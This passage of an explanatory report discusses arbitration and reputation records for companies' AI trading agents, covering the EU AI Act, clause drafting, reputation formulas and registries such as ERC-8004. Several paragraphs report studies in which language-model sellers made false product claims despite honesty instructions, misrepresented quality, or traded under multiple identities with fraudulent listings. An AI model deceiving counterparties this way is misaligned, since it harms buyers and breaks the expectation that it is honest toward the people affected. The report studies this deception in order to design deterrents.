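Formal rules have changed less. A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration* reports that South Korea's 2026 international rules encourage an early discussion of AI, while the International Chamber of Commerce's revised 2026 rules have no express provision on AI. The American provider JAMS has special rules for disputes about AI systems. A drafter could easily mistake these for rules on AI arbitrators.

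### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems for dispute resolution as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, documentation and human oversight, but it does not ban AI arbitrators. The high-risk list includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, and AI "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". An explanatory recital limits the second category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

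| Use | High-risk under this heading? |
|---|---|
| A system that decides a case or drafts the award | Yes |
| A tool that researches the law and applies it to the case for an arbitrator | Yes |
| A tool that only schedules hearings or anonymises documents | No |
| A tool that only summarises the file | Perhaps exempt, as a preparatory task |
| A mediator that carries offers and suggests trades | Unclear; more likely if it predicts how the law applies and the settlement binds |
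| A program that counts correct labels | Probably not, because it applies no law |
| A company's own negotiating agent | No |

No court has tested these readings of the text. A supplier that claims the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks must document its reasons and register the system.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law moved the date for this class to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an AI neutral. The Act can also apply to American suppliers, because it covers systems whose output is used in the EU.

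### A drafter's list

Mayer Brown recommends agreeing on the use of AI early in each dispute, because the tools change too quickly for a clause written years earlier to cover them. Arbitration Matters prefers to deal with it in the clause. The clause should settle who decides, and the first procedural order can name the tools.

Write in the contract:

- The arbitration's legal seat, which determines the courts that hear a challenge. Choose a place whose statute allows the kind of neutral you want.
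- A sentence on each participant's role, such as: "The named system may analyse the evidence and draft the award. The arbitrator must review the evidence, may change any part of the draft, and alone decides."
- A statement that a court may enter judgment on the award, which the Federal Arbitration Act expects.
- A fallback that makes the ruling binding as a contract term if a court refuses to treat it as an award.
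- The signature that releases the escrow money, the waiting period, and what happens if someone goes to court in the meantime.

Before any agent trades, have an authorised person sign the agreement for each company.

Disclose during the case:

- The system's name, version and operator, and any change to them before the award.
- The tasks it will perform, with a short deadline for objections, so that nobody can save an objection until after losing.
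- Any authority the system found that neither party cited, so that both can check it and respond before the award.

Keep:

- The arbitrator's dated notes or provisional view from before the AI draft, and every later version.
- The instructions given to the system and its replies.
- For each citation, a copy of the source, the passage the arbitrator relied on and the name of the person who read it.

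The arbitrator or institution should keep these records under seal, because they reveal the deliberations. It should keep them for at least three years, because a winner has that long to ask an American court to confirm a New York Convention award.

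## Recording the outcome in a party's reputation

Enforcing the dataset buyer's $2,000 award in court could cost more than $2,000, so a seller that already has the money may decide not to pay. A public record of unpaid awards gives it a reason to pay. Suppose the seller makes $40,000 profit a year on sales of $200,000. If an entry about the unpaid award drives away more than 5% of a year's sales, the seller loses more than $2,000 in profit, so paying the award would have been cheaper. Later buyers can also see the entry and insist on escrow or start with a small order.

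No ruling against a company's agent is public, so nobody has published figures on how one affects the company's later deals. The best evidence comes from online marketplaces where the traders are people. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu reported in 2010 that eBay sellers' sales grew by about 5% a week before their first negative rating and shrank by about 8% a week after it, though whatever caused the rating may explain part of the fall. A bad rating is also less of a deterrent to a seller who plans to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site.

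A bad record should also change how the company's agent behaves, but the agent may not link the record to its own conduct. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four language models write product listings in a simulated market. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the claims the models added were false, even when they were told to be honest. Lower ratings and lost sales barely changed this on their own. When the researchers also sent the agent a short note after each fall, telling it to watch its score and reconsider what it had changed, false claims dropped by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that loses a dispute should therefore put the ruling into its agent's instructions rather than expect the agent to learn from falling sales.

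### Whose record it should be

The record should belong to the principal. A company can quickly replace an agent, and if the record belonged to the agent, the history of lost disputes would disappear with it. Rulings under ADRP, Stone's draft, would name the principal, since only principals can be parties. AB Support's *Agent Justice Protocol* (2026), a proposal from a company that designs such systems, instead gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 1,000, so a company could retire a high-risk agent and start again with a new one.

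Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else. The ratings stay with the token, so a dishonest operator could buy one that already has good ratings.

Each entry should still list the agent's model, version and a hash of its instructions. If 50 companies use the same purchasing agent and it misreads the same clause for three of them, the other 47 will want to know. A company that has replaced a faulty agent should be able to add a dated note saying so, but the company's score should not reset.

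### A score from clean deals and lost disputes

One simple score is the beta reputation rule, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002. Every operator starts with one good deal and one bad one, and each real deal adds to one side or the other:

score = (clean deals + 1) ÷ (clean deals + lost disputes + 2)

An operator with 98 clean deals and two lost disputes scores 99 ÷ 102, or 97%, because the formula adds two imaginary deals to every record, one clean and one ending in a lost dispute. This prevents a newcomer from reaching 100% after a single sale. A newcomer starts at 50%, rises to 67% after one clean deal and reaches 95% after 18 clean deals with no lost disputes.

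Suppose a rival files 10 baseless claims over deals that went well. If the registry counts every dispute filed, the operator has 88 clean deals and 12 bad ones, and its score falls to 87%. This costs the rival only the filing fees, even under a draft that makes it forfeit them. The registry should therefore count only disputes that a neutral decided against the operator.

| Operator | Clean deals | Counted against it | Score |
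|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Established operator | 98 | 2 | 97% |
| The same, with 10 baseless filings counted | 88 | 12 | 87% |
| Large operator | 9,980 | 20 | 99.8% |
| Small operator | 18 | 2 | 86% |

The two bottom rows show why raw counts mislead. The large operator has lost ten times as many disputes as the small one, but it lost a dispute in only one of every 500 deals, compared with one in ten for the small operator.

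In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake. An honest seller kept 96% of its sales under the beta rule, 91% under a rule that lowered its rating in proportion to complaints, and all of them under a rule that ignored complaints up to a rate of 7.5%. A score based on a neutral's findings needs a smaller margin for error. If an honest operator has ten disputes in 1,000 deals and the neutral gets one wrong, the operator's score drops by only a tenth of a point.

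A long clean history can hide a recent decline. An operator that completes 998 deals without trouble and then loses ten disputes in a row still scores 98.9%, but if the registry counts only the last 100 deals, it scores 89%. The score can also mislead when one award covers many orders. If an arbitrator finds that 400 of an operator's 1,000 orders were faulty, the registry should count 400 lost deals, which gives a score of 60%. Counting the award as a single loss would give 99.8%.

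The score also needs to reflect deal size, because otherwise a newcomer could reach 95% with 18 clean sales of a cent each and then take a $5,000 order. Publishing a separate score for each range of deal values would solve this.

### Disputes that leave no trace

A seller that settles every valid claim privately keeps a perfect score, so the next buyer has no warning, though past customers may be content. Recording lost disputes also raises the amount a seller will pay to settle. Suppose a lost dispute on its record would cost the dataset seller $2,000 in later business. After the mediator's re-scored sample, the seller put the buyer's chance of winning at 55% and would have paid up to $3,350. The expected loss of business adds 55% of $2,000, or $1,100, so the seller should now be willing to pay up to $4,450. The buyer would still accept anything above $2,650. A settlement becomes more likely,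 but the buyer can push for a larger refund than its claim is worth.

This pressure is much worse if filings count against a party's record. If the seller thinks a claim has a 5% chance of succeeding, it should pay up to $950 to keep the claim from being filed: $250 for the risk of losing the $5,000, $600 for the cost of arbitration and $100 for the risk to its record. If the filing alone damaged its record, it should pay up to $2,850.

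Registries can reduce the first problem by publishing how many filed disputes each company settled, without giving the terms or counting the settlements in its score. A company with 30 settlements in 100 deals would then have to explain them. Disputes settled before anyone files would still not appear, but publishing those too would discourage the cheapest way of ending a dispute.

Some victims say nothing because they fear retaliation. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and a buyer who left a negative rating could expect one in return. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated from about 51,000 rare coin auctions that only about 79% of buyers were satisfied, although about 99% of the ratings were positive. In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl later found that buyers' satisfaction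 rose after the change and that sellers did not leave the site at a higher rate, which suggests that existing sellers started to behave better.

eBay's rule against sellers leaving negative feedback for buyers would be a mistake in trade between companies, because buyers can also be at fault, for example by refusing to pay for good work. It would be better for the arbitration institution to post every final award on the losing side's record. The winner then doesn't decide whether to publish, so the loser has less reason to retaliate. A small buyer may still be afraid to file a claim against its only supplier. A contract clause can forbid either side from cancelling existing orders because of a claim, but it can't make the supplier accept new ones.

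Unreported failures inflate scores because the registry counts them as clean deals. If five of an operator's 100 deals go wrong and only one buyer files and wins, the operator scores 98%. If all five buyers file and win, it scores 94%.

### Returning under a new name

An operator with 40 clean deals and 60 lost disputes scores 40%. If it returns under a new name, it starts at 50%. A higher starting score would make changing names more attractive, while a lower one would penalise honest newcomers.

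An operator with a good reputation may still gain by abandoning it. In 2006 Paul Resnick and colleagues reported an experiment in which an established eBay dealer sold matched sets of postcards under its own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when the dealer used its own name. For a seller with sales of $50,000 a year, that premium is worth about $4,000 a year, less than the seller would gain by taking payment for one $5,000 order and not delivering it.

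Software makes it even easier to take on a new name. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a single language-model agent that trades under several identities at once, using differently worded fraudulent listings. According to *AgentValve* (2026), blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026.

Tying the record to a company's registration number makes it more expensive to start again under a new name, though forming a new company is cheap in many countries. The registry should also list the company's owners, so that a new company with the same owners inherits the old record.

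A deposit protects the buyer even on a first deal. Lei and colleagues simulated a market in which GPT-4o played buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew the true quality of the goods. With ratings alone, the sellers misrepresented quality. Deception fell in another version, where a seller could attach a deposit to a listing. A buyer could challenge the listing for a fixed fee and received the deposit if the seller had lied. Suppose the dataset seller would save $1,500 by rushing the labels, and the buyer has an 80% chance of catching it. With a $2,000 deposit, rushing would lose the seller $1,600 on average, more than it saves. A challenge always revealed the truth in the simulation, but in the dataset dispute the seller would contest it, and someone would have to decide.

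A third approach measures trust from the buyer's own position. *Anduin*, by Ramji, Zeng and other researchers at Circle (2026), derives ratings from 66 million payments by agents. To judge an unknown seller, a buyer starts from the sellers it already uses, finds their other customers, and checks whether those customers also paid the unknown seller. In the basic version, the smallest payment along such a path limits how much the path adds to the rating. If the payments are $300, $100 and $50, the path adds $50. Fake customers add nothing unless they also spend money with sellers that the buyer trusts.

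In simulated attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent and was about 23 times harder than under a standard rule based on similar customers. The payments averaged about nine cents, so it is unclear how the method would work for $5,000 orders. A payment shows that someone bought the goods but not whether they were any good, so a seller who had lost many disputes could still rate well.

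### What exists for agents

ERC-8004 is the only one of these designs with substantial use. It has one registry for agents' identities, one for feedback and one for independent checks of their work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every record from the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains, from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 feedback records, but only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed a service.

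The feedback is nearly useless as a warning. Between 98.7% and 100% of it came with no evidence of a payment or task. Most reviewers on each blockchain (from 59% on BNB Smart Chain to 91% on Base) belonged to groups whose funding could be traced to one source. Shared funding alone doesn't prove fraud, since a platform may legitimately set up many accounts, but the largest groups also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another. When the researchers removed these groups' feedback on Base, 87% of the rated agents had no ratings left.

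Manipulating a score costs almost nothing. The registry's own summary is a plain average, and ratings have practically no upper limit. An agent with ten ratings that average 60 could reach 90 with one extra rating of 390, since (10 × 60 + 390) ÷ 11 = 90. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the agent would need 30 perfect ratings, which would cost about eight cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, requiring proof of a real transaction and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account.

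In one version of the specification, when an agent accepts a task, it signs a permission for the customer to leave feedback. This keeps out strangers, but a dishonest seller could block feedback by refusing to sign. In the version that went live, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can leave feedback. An arbitration institution could post its awards this way, though they would appear among thousands of fake ratings.

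The third registry looks like a better place for rulings, since the specification mentions "trusted judges" among the possible checkers. But only the agent's owner or operator can request a check, so a losing seller could keep a ruling out of the registry by not requesting one. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the registry as not yet meaningfully filled, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed launch by May.

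| Design | Whose record | What changes it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | The agent's, and transferable | Ratings, mostly without evidence | In use |
| ADRP | The principal's | Nothing yet | Draft |
| Agent Justice Protocol | The agent's | Investigations and rulings | Proposal |
| Anduin | The seller's, as each buyer sees it | Payments | Tested on past payments and simulated attacks |

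The first version of ADRP logs reputation but does not act on it. Stone says this avoids a circular dependence on trust that nobody has yet earned. Later versions would let frivolous filings damage the filer's reputation. Waiting is sensible, because a score based on the first 20 rulings would mostly reflect chance.

AB Support would use rulings from the start. Its protocol requires an investigation before anyone can file a dispute, and the findings and rulings then change the agent's rating and its risk score, which insurers could use to set prices. The investigation would stop most baseless claims, but in the first version a human investigator must establish the cause, which is too expensive for a $250 order.

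Some evidence suggests that agents respond to reputation when they have it. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language-model agents rated their partners, shared the ratings and dropped partners with bad ones, and this kept cooperation from collapsing. But the experiment did not include business rivals paying for false ratings.

### What to publish, and for how long

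Since arbitration is usually private, the contract must allow publication. A clause could read: "The institution may publish the parties' names, the type of claim, the sum awarded and whether the loser paid within 30 days. It may not publish the evidence or any settlement terms." The most useful of these facts is whether the loser paid, because a company that sometimes loses but always pays is a much safer partner than one that has lost once and ignored the award.

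England and Wales use a similar incentive for court debts. A county court judgment normally stays on a public register for six years, but it comes off if the debtor pays in full within a month. A registry for agents could keep paid awards for a shorter time, perhaps two years, because companies change their models often. Unpaid awards should stay until the loser pays.

Small operators need some protection when scores cover a short period. A company with five deals a year would have only ten in two years, and one lost dispute would reduce its score to 83%. The registry should therefore always show the number of deals beside the score. Someone must also check that number, since an operator that reports its own clean deals can invent them. Payment records are the obvious check, though two accomplices can create false records by paying each other.

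### Correcting an overturned award

The institution should post an award immediately but mark it as open to challenge, and count it in the score only after the deadline for a challenge has passed. If a court annuls the award, the registry should stop counting it that day but should not mark the operator as cleared, because an annulment can leave the claim itself undecided, as it did in the Quebec case.

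Stone keeps both the original ruling and the appeal ruling forever, and the later one takes precedence. That works for appeals within the system, but the draft has no message for reporting that a court has annulled a ruling. A program that followed the draft literally would continue to treat the annulled ruling as valid until another arbitrator signed a new one.

Permanent records make corrections harder. In ERC-8004, only the reviewer can revoke a rating, and revoking marks the rating but doesn't delete it. A winner who posted the award could demand money to revoke it, which is another reason to leave posting to the institution. The institution should put only a hash on the blockchain and keep the names and details on its own server, where it can correct or remove them. Other websites will copy the scores, so each published score should carry an expiry date, perhaps a week ahead, after which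 agents must fetch a new one.

### The neutral's own record

Arbitrators and AI neutrals need a record too. Stone's index of rulings also lists the arbitrator and the result, so anyone with access to it could compile such a record. The record should show how many cases the neutral has decided, how often each side won, how long the rulings took, and how many were appealed or annulled.

Reversal rates are easy to misread. Suppose an arbitrator has issued 200 rulings, the losers appealed ten, and the appeal panels reversed four. The reversal rate is 2% of all rulings or 40% of those appealed, and neither figure shows how many of the other 190 were wrong. The registry should publish the numbers of rulings, appeals and reversals. Arbitrators who know that reversals count may also follow earlier rulings too closely, so the random checks that Stone recommends are a better measure. For mediators,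 the share of settlements that both companies carried out is more useful than the share of cases settled.

A neutral's misconduct should also affect the records of the companies it judged. Under Stone's draft, a ruling remains valid if the arbitrator had the right credentials when signing it, even if the registry withdraws them later. That is reasonable when credentials expire. But if the registry withdrew them because the arbitrator took bribes, every company that lost before that arbitrator should be able to ask for a review, and the registry should leave those rulings out of reputation scores until the review is finished.
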